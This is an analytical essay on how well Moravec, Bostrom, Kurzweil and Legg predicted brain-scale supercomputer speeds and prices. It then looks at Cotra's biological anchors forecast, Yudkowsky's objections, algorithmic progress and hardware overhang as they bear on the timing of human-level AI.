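Moravec, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, the best-known forecasters of brain-scale hardware between 1998 and 2009, mostly predicted the dates of the record machines to within two years. They were less accurate about memory and the neuroscience they expected to turn hardware into intelligence, and their price forecasts ranged from roughly right to far too optimistic. Legg published *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) on his blog a year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

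### The method and the crossing dates

A simple formula gives the date on which the growing record should reach a brain estimate. If the record is S, the brain estimate is B, and speed doubles every D months, then

wait in months = D × log2(B/S).

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, based his forecasts on the December 1997 speed record of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, was 67 times as high, or 6.1 doublings away. Computers would reach it at the start of 2004 if speed doubled every 12 months, or in early 2007 if it doubled every 18. Bostrom's own upper estimate of 10^17 was 16 doublings away, so they would reach it at the end of 2013 or the end of 2021 at the same rates. His published ranges, 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper, are up to two years later than these dates,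 and he doesn't explain the difference.

The table shows when the fastest machine on the TOP500 first passed each power of ten on HPL.

| FLOP/s | Machine | First list | Brain estimate at this level | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | Moravec, 1998 | 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom) |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | Carlsmith, 2020: more likely than not enough | |
| 10^16 | K | November 2011 | Kurzweil, 2005 | By 2010 (Kurzweil) |
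| 10^17 | Summit | June 2018 | Bostrom's upper estimate, 1998; top of Carlsmith's range | 2015 to 2024 (Bostrom) |
| 10^18 | Frontier | June 2022 | Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network, 2008 | 2020 (Legg) |

Using theoretical peak instead of HPL speed would change some of these dates. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak of 125 petaflop/s in June 2016 but reached 93 on HPL, so by peak speed the record passed 10^17 flop/s two years before Summit.

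### Moravec

Moravec revised his forecast several times, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In the early 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second. In 1974 he calculated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new microprocessors. By the end of the decade he expected reaching it to take about 20 years, and only if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. ASCI Red passed 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997 at Sandia, one of those laboratories. By then Moravec had raised his brain estimate to 10^13, and he soon raised it again.

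In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the speed needed to match the brain at 10^14 instructions per second. He judged that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of this and that their successors a decade later would be "more than powerful enough". If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Roadrunner reached ten times the required speed in 2008. By a conversion that Grace (2015) took from Sandberg and Bostrom, Moravec's figure is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which BlueGene/L had already passed in November 2004.

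Moravec wrongly thought that nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitating one human when millions of real humans were available. Companies now build AI data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Much of the explanation is in Moravec's paper. He expected manufacturers to train programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer, then copy the results into large numbers of robots. An expensive training run can pay for itself if enough customers use the copies.

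His forecast for AI was later and vaguer than his forecast for hardware. He compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by rising computer power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the peaks to be submerged within half a century, by about 2048.

### Bostrom

Both of Bostrom's 1998 ranges contain the actual date, though they are four and nine years wide. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) more boldly forecast that the record would pass 10^17 before 2019. Summit did so six months before that deadline, but two errors in the forecast had cancelled out. Bostrom started from IBM's plan to build a machine called Blue Gene with a speed of 10^15 by about 2005, and allowed two years per doubling, which gives 2018. The BlueGene/L of June 2005 had only a seventh of the planned speed,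 but the record then doubled about every 16 months until Summit, fast enough to make up the difference.

He also allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to hardware as fast as the record machine. They had access to hardware at the 10^17 level less than ten years after the record machine reached it. By August 2024, the largest AI site had a 16-bit peak of about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Bostrom and Moravec were much less accurate about memory. Both relied on the historical ratio of about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck in brain simulations. K had about 0.13 bytes for each FLOP/s of HPL speed, and LineShine has about 0.006. Bostrom's reasoning also depended on a high firing rate. He assumed that a synapse stores about one byte and carries 100 signals per second, so a simulation would need far more operations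 per second than bytes. At one signal per second, most of that difference disappears. On K, memory limited the size of the simulated network.

Bostrom's guesses about software were less accurate than his hardware dates. He thought that by about 2012 neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to implement them on a computer, but they still don't understand them that well. He also wrote that backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but companies now use it to train their largest models. The 1998 paper outlines a case for superhuman AI by 2033, though in a 2008 postscript Bostrom put the probability of that at less than 50 per cent.

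### Kurzweil and the two Japanese supercomputers

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that brain-scale hardware would need to perform 10^16 calculations per second. Answering questions about the book, he said he expected supercomputers to reach that speed around the end of the decade and mentioned "two Japanese efforts" to do so. He told Computerworld that Japan had "just announced two supercomputers" that would reach it by 2010.

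One of these was almost certainly the project that became K. In May 2005, Business Recorder's *Japan eyes advanced supercomputer as early as 2010* (2005) reported that Japan's science ministry wanted a machine with more than 10^15 calculations per second by the fiscal year ending in March 2011. By July, according to UPI's *Japan to develop fastest supercomputer* (2005), the target was 10 petaflop/s, and the machine was to be completed in 2010 for $716 million to $895 million. Web Japan reported that development would begin in fiscal 2006, and Fujitsu (2009) dates the start of K's conceptual design to September 2006. Slides by Sato, of the University of Tsukuba, call the 10 petaflop/s project "Kei Soku Keisanki", roughly "*kei*-speed computer". *Kei* means 10^16 and later gave K its name.

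The second machine is harder to identify. Nature's *Japan accelerates global supercomputer war* (2005) described Japanese groups competing to retake the record, so Kurzweil may have meant a rival proposal. Or he may have counted the ministry's May and July plans as two machines. Only K arrived near the date he gave. The next Japanese machine to pass 10 petaflop/s on HPL was Oakforest-PACS, in November 2016.

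K was therefore about a year late by Kurzweil's forecast. The forecast's closeness is weak evidence for his theory of steady exponential growth, because his date matched a government schedule that he cited. His rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every year would have given a more accurate date. In June 2005, BlueGene/L's 136.8 teraflop/s was 6.2 doublings short of 10 petaflop/s, so the rule gives August 2011. K reached the target in a test that October.

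The date also depended on which of his brain estimates he used. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The HPL record first passed that level in June 2013, with Tianhe-2.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct". The second category includes events he thought were only a few years away, which he counted because he had made his predictions by decade. By that standard, K's delay would hardly matter. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an outside review of his record, argues that many predictions can follow from the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and a high total is less impressive than it looks.

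Kurzweil's claims about AI should be judged separately. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but neuroscientists have nothing close to that. He also forecast that by 2029, which is still ahead, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. AI Impacts objects that he did not measure software progress in years, so his argument doesn't show that software would be ready when the hardware was, though he never claimed that hardware would be enough. If companies do meet his date, the brain scans that he expected to supply the algorithms will probably have contributed little.

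### Legg

Legg wrote his post in December 2009, while he was working on theoretical neuroscience in London. He plotted the estimated HPL speeds of the fastest computers over 50 years. He extended the graph with two machines under construction and an exaflop/s machine that IBM was discussing for 2019, which he marked in grey as more speculative. People had told him in 1990 and 2000 that speeds couldn't keep growing at this rate for another decade. He predicted that the growth would continue, with speeds reaching about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020.

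At the end of 2020 the record was Fugaku's 442 petaflop/s, a little under half of Legg's figure. Frontier passed 10^18 in May 2022, 17 months late, which also fulfilled Diesmann's looser forecast of exascale computers within a decade of 2013. Fugaku had already reached 1.4 exaflop/s on the low-precision benchmark in June 2020, but Legg's graph used HPL. When he wrote, the fastest machine was Jaguar, at 1.76 petaflop/s, so he was forecasting a 570-fold rise in 11 years, compared with an actual rise of 250-fold.

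He also expected 10^20 FLOP/s before 2030, "even if things slow down a bit from 2020 onwards". That would require a 45-fold rise from LineShine's speed, as measured by HPL. The record would have to double every seven or eight months until the end of 2029, compared with every 23 months since K. At the growth rate since K, it would reach 10^20 FLOP/s in late 2036.

AI data centres probably passed a 16-bit peak speed of 10^20 operations per second in late 2024, when the largest site reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents. They might still miss Legg's target on HPL, which measures 64-bit speed. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of H100s, each as fast on HPL as those in Microsoft's Eagle, it would score about 57 exaflop/s. It would score far less with newer chips that have few 64-bit circuits.

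Legg concluded that computer power was unlikely to remain an obstacle to human-level AI and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help them search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He thought scientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. He considered the cortex the hard part, and did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within about ten years machine-learning research would produce models powerful enough to take over the cortex's role.

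Legg gave 2025 as his most likely year for roughly human-level AI. His mean was 2028, because he assigned some probability to the 2030s, and his 90 per cent interval was 2018 to 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that Legg needed to explain why other experts disagreed if he gave such a narrow interval. Shulman's example was Josh Tenenbaum, who works on AI and neuroscience at MIT. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing. Those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted that this could be selection bias.

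Shulman's objection is a good one, because the HPL curve gave Legg evidence about when machines would be fast enough but hardly any about how long it would take to find the algorithms. The year Legg thought most likely has now passed without agreement that anyone has built human-level AI. The forecast is hard to judge, because he also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened. His interval does not end for another ten years.

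### The record machine and the thousand-dollar machine

Moravec argued that a human-like machine would be worth building only if it was cheaper than a person, which he took to mean about $1,000 for its "brain". A record-setting supercomputer costs hundreds of thousands of times as much, so he and Kurzweil each gave a later date for affordable brain-scale hardware than for a brain-scale supercomputer.

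| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Reached by 2009 with 32-bit numbers |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | By about 2030 | Reached by 2025 with 16-bit numbers, but with far too little memory |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 | Still costs tens of thousands of dollars or more |

Graphics processors made Moravec's 1988 forecast come true early. In 2004 a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech cost about $6 million, a record low for its speed of just over 10^13 operations per second. By the end of 2009, according to Legg, a PC with two high-end graphics cards could multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers at about the same speed. The cluster's speed was measured in 64-bit arithmetic, so the price fell less than this comparison suggests.

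Moravec's later price curve also held up well. In 2015, 17 years after he published it, Grace estimated that one gigaflop/s cost about $3, compared with about $1 on the curve. Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 graphics card in January 2025 at $999, although shops have often charged more. Its peak speed is about 56 teraflop/s with 32-bit numbers and up to about 225 with 16-bit numbers. The card meets Moravec's speed requirement, but its 16 gigabytes of memory are only about 1/6,000 of the 100 terabytes he also wanted.

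Kurzweil's forecast was much too optimistic. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he based it on the semiconductor industry's projections. In 2020, his deadline, Nvidia's $699 RTX 3080 had a peak of about 30 teraflop/s with 32-bit numbers and 120 with 16-bit numbers. Even at the lower precision, reaching 10^16 flop/s took about 84 cards, which cost $59,000. With the RTX 5080 it takes 44 cards, which cost $44,000, so the price fell by only a quarter in more than four years. These prices exclude the computers that hold the cards and the network that connects them. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for a complete data centre, the same 16-bit speed would cost about $320,000.

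Kurzweil's dates for the record machine and the $1,000 one were also hard to reconcile. The Japanese machine was supposed to deliver 10^16 in 2010 for at least $716 million. To reach $1,000 by 2020, the price would have had to halve about every six months, twice as fast as his usual rule. Part of the gap exists because a supercomputer's price includes a fast network and a lot of memory, but a program that imitates a brain may need those too.

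A purchase price of $1,000 is also lower than hardware needs to reach to compete with human workers. Spread over five years of continuous use, it comes to about 2 cents an hour before electricity. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* used a threshold of $100 an hour, roughly the cost of well-paid labour, which is over 4,000 times as high. If prices halve every two years, hardware reaches the AI Impacts threshold about 24 years before the $1,000 one. At $3 an hour for an H100, renting Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s costs about $30 an hour at 16-bit precision and $450 at 64-bit, so only the 16-bit price meets the AI Impacts threshold.

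AI Impacts applied its threshold to communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It estimated in 2015 that matching the brain's TEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. AI Impacts called its figure for the price trend "fairly wild", so the forecast dates deserve little weight.

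### Extrapolating to higher brain estimates

The same formula gives dates for the brain estimates that no machine has reached. These start from LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s in June 2026:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | What it stands for | Doublings needed | Date at the growth rate since K | Date at the rate from 1993 to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | Spiking network, from Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs | 2.2 | 2030 | 2028 |
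| 2 × 10^21 | Deep network for every neuron | 9.8 | 2045 | 2036 |
| 10^22 | Electrophysiology | 12.2 | 2049 | 2039 |
| 10^25 | Metabolome | 22.1 | 2068 | 2049 |

Reaching 10^22 would take log2(10^22 / (2.198 × 10^18)) = 12.15 doublings. That is 23 years at 22.7 months per doubling, or just under 13 years at 12.7 months.

Small errors in the doubling time change these dates a lot, because the formula multiplies each error by the number of doublings. For 10^22, one extra month per doubling delays the date by a year. Measuring recent growth from Tianhe-1A instead of K shortens the doubling time to 19.2 months and gives 2045. Measuring from Tianhe-2 lengthens it to 25.9 months and gives 2052. Both are reasonable starting points, but the choice between them moves the date by seven years.

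Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power have a modest but real effect on the forecast date. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that raising his estimate tenfold would delay the date by only three to five years. At the growth rate since the K computer, the delay would be more than six years.

In his 2005 postscript, for example, Bostrom started from the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which planned to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a 22.8 teraflop/s computer. He scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for the entire brain. That multiplies the computer's speed by a million, which covers 10 billion neurons, somewhat fewer than the cortex has. His own figure of 10^11 neurons for the whole brain gives 2.3 × 10^20. The first estimate puts the crossing in 2032, and the second puts it in 2039.

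The formula also leaves out electricity. At LineShine's efficiency, a 10^22 FLOP/s machine would draw 192 gigawatts. If efficiency keeps doubling every 29 months, as it did between K and LineShine, the machine would need about 260 megawatts in 2049 but nearly 5 gigawatts in 2039. The best efficiency has improved by only 12 per cent since 2023, so even in 2049 the machine may need much more power or a new kind of chip.

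The choice of numerical precision makes the biggest difference. Colossus 2 has an estimated 16-bit peak of 1.46 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, a site will pass 10^22 FLOP/s in mid-2028, about 21 years before the HPL record does. That site might not be able to run the electrophysiological simulation for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^22 FLOP/s, because the simulation might need higher precision and the processors would have to exchange data at every step.

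## Does brain-scale hardware tell us when human-level AI arrives?

The K computer reached Kurzweil's figure for the brain in 2011, but human-level AI did not follow. The figure may still be right, because a fast enough computer also needs an intelligent program, and finding one may take far more computation than running it. Since 2020, forecasters have also tried to estimate how much computation that search would take. Their best-known forecast put human-level AI in the early 2050s, but many of them now think that is about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms have improved faster than they assumed.

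### From fast hardware to human-level AI

The simplest version of the argument goes as follows:

1. A brain performs B operations per second and produces human intelligence, so some program that needs about B operations per second could do the same.
2. Computers can now perform B operations per second.
3. Only the program is missing, so human-level AI should arrive soon.

The safest assumption is that such a program exists, as long as B is an estimate of what would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that B is too high, because a well-designed mind could use fewer operations than a brain. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do one step after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not always the other way round. This is a good reason to think that programs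 that need less computation exist, but not that researchers will find one first.

Whether computers can already perform B operations per second depends on the estimate of B and on the type of program, as K's slow brain simulation showed.

The weak step is the conclusion that AI should arrive soon, because the other steps don't establish how long it will take to find the program. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary dialogue, Moravec gives the best available defence. Evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of computation shouldn't need much longer to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders. A rough calculation supports his example. If 10^11 neurons need 10^15 FLOP/s, each neuron needs 10^4 FLOP/s, so a spider with 100,000 neurons needs about 10^9. Ordinary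 personal computers passed that speed over twenty years ago, but engineers did not get spider-like robots when that happened.

### Running a mind and finding one

With artificial neural networks, we can easily compare the computation needed to run a program with the computation needed to find it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token of training text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter.

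OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. Generating text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so writing ten tokens per second takes 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in total. At its HPL speed, K could have run about 3,000 copies of GPT-3 at once, but training the model would have taken almost a year.

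K's output in a year is a convenient unit for comparing training runs. At 10.51 petaflop/s, a K-year is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Computation | FLOP | Time on K |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 48 seconds |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 0.95 years |
| A human brain over 30 years, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 9.5 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 years |
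| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 60 years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,500 years |
| Colossus 2 for 100 days, at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak | 5 × 10^27 | 15,000 years |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, since OpenAI and xAI have not published their own. DeepSeek's figure is calculated from the size of its model and training text. The last row is a calculation of what the largest AI site could do, not a reported run.

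These times are too short because they assume that K would run continuously at its HPL speed. Companies usually get only a third to a half of their chips' peak speed in training. At 40 per cent of the peak available to ordinary programs, K would have taken about two years and four months to train GPT-3. Companies also train mostly at lower precision, which would not have made K any faster.

The K computer had the hardware to train GPT-3. Training a model of that size takes roughly 3 terabytes of memory, or 0.2 per cent of what K had. But GPT-3's design, the Transformer, did not exist until 2017, and much of the training text did not yet exist. Researchers also had no reason to give a national supercomputer to one neural network for two years. At $3 an hour for an H100, the same training run would now cost about $660,000.

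How GPT-4's training compares with a human life depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the training used about 20 times as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a brain's 30-year total runs from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4 used between 2,000 times that total and a fifth of it. The 30-year total also excludes evolution, which shaped the brain's structure before birth and is part of what it took to produce a human mind.

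### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written when Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed attempt to turn brain estimates into training costs. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders, defines in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Such AI need not match people at everything.

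Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and gave each estimate a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | K-years | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 30,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 30 million | 20% |
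| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 9 billion | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 90 billion | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 3 × 10^14 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 3 × 10^17 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

The **lifetime** estimate starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She then nearly ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, somebody would already have built a very profitable system. This raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

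**Neural network.** Cotra assumed a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient. Networks of the kind in use in 2020 would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters at that size, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training such a model takes

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons.

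A horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge whether a model's attempt went well. It is about a second for guessing the next word, and could be months or years for learning a profession. The number of horizons grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. Multiplying 10^16 FLOP per second by a horizon of 32 seconds and by 3 × 10^13 horizons gives about 10^31 FLOP, her median for short horizons. Her medium horizons centre on about nine hours and her long ones on about a year.

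The **genome anchor** keeps the brain-sized model and long horizons but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome, which reduces the training needed. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but thought the genome might indicate how much of the training must involve long horizons.

**Evolution.** Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. She thought researchers could probably do better than evolution. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft at a professional level, used less computation in training than evolution used in one second.

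The length of the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, and her simple model shows why. Suppose a fixed share of the training goes to skills with one-second horizons, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second horizons, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody had measured that share. At 80 per cent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. At 20 per cent, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. By comparison, Carlsmith's whole range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000.

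Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the required computation, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

She has since moved her forecasts earlier. In 2022 her median for transformative AI was about 2040, and she gave a 15 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2030. In early 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she gave a 10 per cent chance that AI systems would take over all of AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of that year. That is a different milestone, but she would hardly have given it 10 per cent if she still expected transformative AI in the 2050s.

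### Faster progress in algorithms

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that matching AlexNet at recognising images took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system yet performs. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

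This assumption turned out to be the biggest error, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's model and a later version of it with Epoch AI's measurements:

- Computation for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year.
- Algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, compared with about 1.3 in Cotra's model.
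- Together these multiply what a training run can achieve by about 10.7 a year. Cotra had expected about 3.6.

Cotra's medium-horizon estimate is 11 orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, closing that gap would take roughly 20 years from 2020, until around 2040. At 10.7 times a year, it would take just under 11 years, until about 2031. Cotra's date was later than 2040 because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into the later version of the model, the result was 2030.

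The calculation assumes that both trends continue. By 2031 the largest training run would need about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, over 50 times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. If the largest AI site keeps doubling in size every seven months, it would be big enough for that run in 2030, but at today's prices it would cost more than $2 trillion.

The figure for algorithmic progress is also uncertain. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and other published improvements added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, whose advantage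 grows with the amount of computation. Efficiency therefore improved much more slowly at small scales than the overall estimate implies, and a single yearly multiplier does not show this difference.

For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a sixth of the training computation. Part of the improvement came from better training data, some of it written by other AI models, so algorithms don't account for the whole sixfold reduction.

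### Do the anchors limit the date at all?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the brain's computation is the wrong quantity for forecasting human-level AI. He says the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Graphs of computing growth show only the first. An estimate of the brain's computation doesn't provide the other two, because it describes how much computation evolution's design uses, and researchers will use a different design.

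He compares this to energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. People see at once that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks they would dismiss comparisons of computation just as quickly if they knew how each kind of mind used computation.

The analogy is a fair criticism of the simplest hardware argument but too harsh a criticism of Cotra's. Engineers can't tell from a machine's energy use which programs it can run, but operations per second and training computation do limit that. Her neural-network anchors also describe a method that researchers were already using and had seen improve with scale.

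He also objects to assuming that better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs at a steady rate. At Cotra's rate, he says, a program using only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He found that absurd. Gundlach and colleagues' results support his objection, because if older methods scale worse, the extra computation they need grows with the difficulty of the task and may become impossible to supply.

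Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors give a loose upper limit on the arrival date. If one expensive way of building transformative AI becomes affordable in a certain year, someone will probably have built it by then, either that way or by a cheaper one. New methods can only bring the date forward. Cotra made the same point in her report, but she treated her median as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data, could cause delays.

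An upper limit holds only if the expensive method works. Yudkowsky doubted this in 2021 and suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would produce something like GPT-4 and not much more. AI systems have since gone well past GPT-4. This counts against him, but not decisively, because companies also added new training methods and, from 2024, let models reason at length before answering. Still, Alexander sees no change so far on the scale Yudkowsky seemed to expect, and the trends Cotra relied on have mostly held.

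Yudkowsky was nearly as sceptical about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. He mentioned them as an example of how researchers might reduce the compute needed, but said he didn't expect them to succeed. DeepSeek-V3 and many other leading models now work this way, so he was wrong about the technique, though he was right that researchers would find methods that need less compute than the one Cotra used for her estimate.

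Yudkowsky also pointed out that forecasters tend to place human-level AI about thirty years from the time of writing, a pattern he credits to the author Charles Platt. Cotra's 2020 median fits this pattern suspiciously well. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away and that others who read the same report settled on fifteen or less, so the method did not force a thirty-year estimate. But that range also means the method left readers a lot of freedom, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint more than it rebuts it.

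### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when the software to use it first appears. Sotala (2010) argued in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* that the more hardware improves before the first human-level program, the greater that program's advantage over people will be. A program that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would have occupied all of Roadrunner in 2008. K could have run ten copies in 2011, and Colossus 2 has enough 16-bit peak speed to run more than a million.

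The opposing view is that plentiful computation produces software, so little computing power goes unused for lack of software. Training turns computation directly into a program, and researchers need many trial runs to discover which designs work. Gundlach and colleagues' findings fit this view, since an experimenter with only small computers would have seen little benefit from the Transformer.

The history since K supports each side for a different period. K could have trained AlexNet, the network that started the neural network boom in 2012, in 48 seconds, so hardware was then far ahead of what AI researchers knew how to use. From AlexNet to GPT-3, the computation in leading training runs rose about 600,000-fold, while the speed of the fastest supercomputer rose about 25-fold. Most of the growth in training computation must therefore have come from using a larger share of the hardware that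 companies could already buy, for longer and at lower precision. AI companies took about eight years to use up this hardware overhang. They now build data centres specifically for training, so they have much less idle hardware to draw on.

Even if companies use every new chip immediately, many copies of the first human-level program could run as soon as it is trained. If training takes 10^28 FLOP and running one copy takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a company needs about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to finish training in 100 days. The same machines can then run about 1.2 million copies at once. So on the view that computation produces software, there is no overhang from idle chips, but there is still one because training takes far more computation than running.

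### What has happened since K

Computation in the largest known training runs rose about a billionfold from AlexNet in 2012 to Grok 4 in 2025, while the record HPL speed rose about a hundredfold. Over that period AI systems went from labelling photographs to doing hours of skilled work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models went from completing under 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40 per cent. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The estimate is very uncertain (the range is 5 to 66 hours), but Planned Obsolescence reports that the model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra now expects the task length at which models succeed about half the time to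 pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

This is roughly what we would expect if the resources needed to find a program matter more than the speed needed to run it. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from computation alone, because data and algorithms improved at the same time and the companies with the most chips also hired many of the best researchers.

People who think the brain comparisons were roughly right point to the dates forecast for human-level AI. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010, his later revision to 2040, and Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, made around 2000, of the late 2020s. Karnofsky considers even Moravec's first forecast impressive if one allows it a decade of error, because most predictions about unfamiliar technology are very wrong after thirty years. If human-level AI arrives around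 2030, three of the four forecasts will have been off by about ten years or less.

If the later forecasts prove right, that would be weaker evidence for predicting human-level AI from hardware than it seems. Moravec's 1988 forecast took its date directly from the year he expected supercomputers to match the brain, and it is the one that failed. The later dates look better because the forecasters allowed extra time for software or for brain-scale hardware to become cheap.

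Alexander makes a stronger case for Cotra's version. He notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that correcting only her rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast close to what many people in the field now expect. But their expectation is also a forecast, so agreement with it can't confirm the model.

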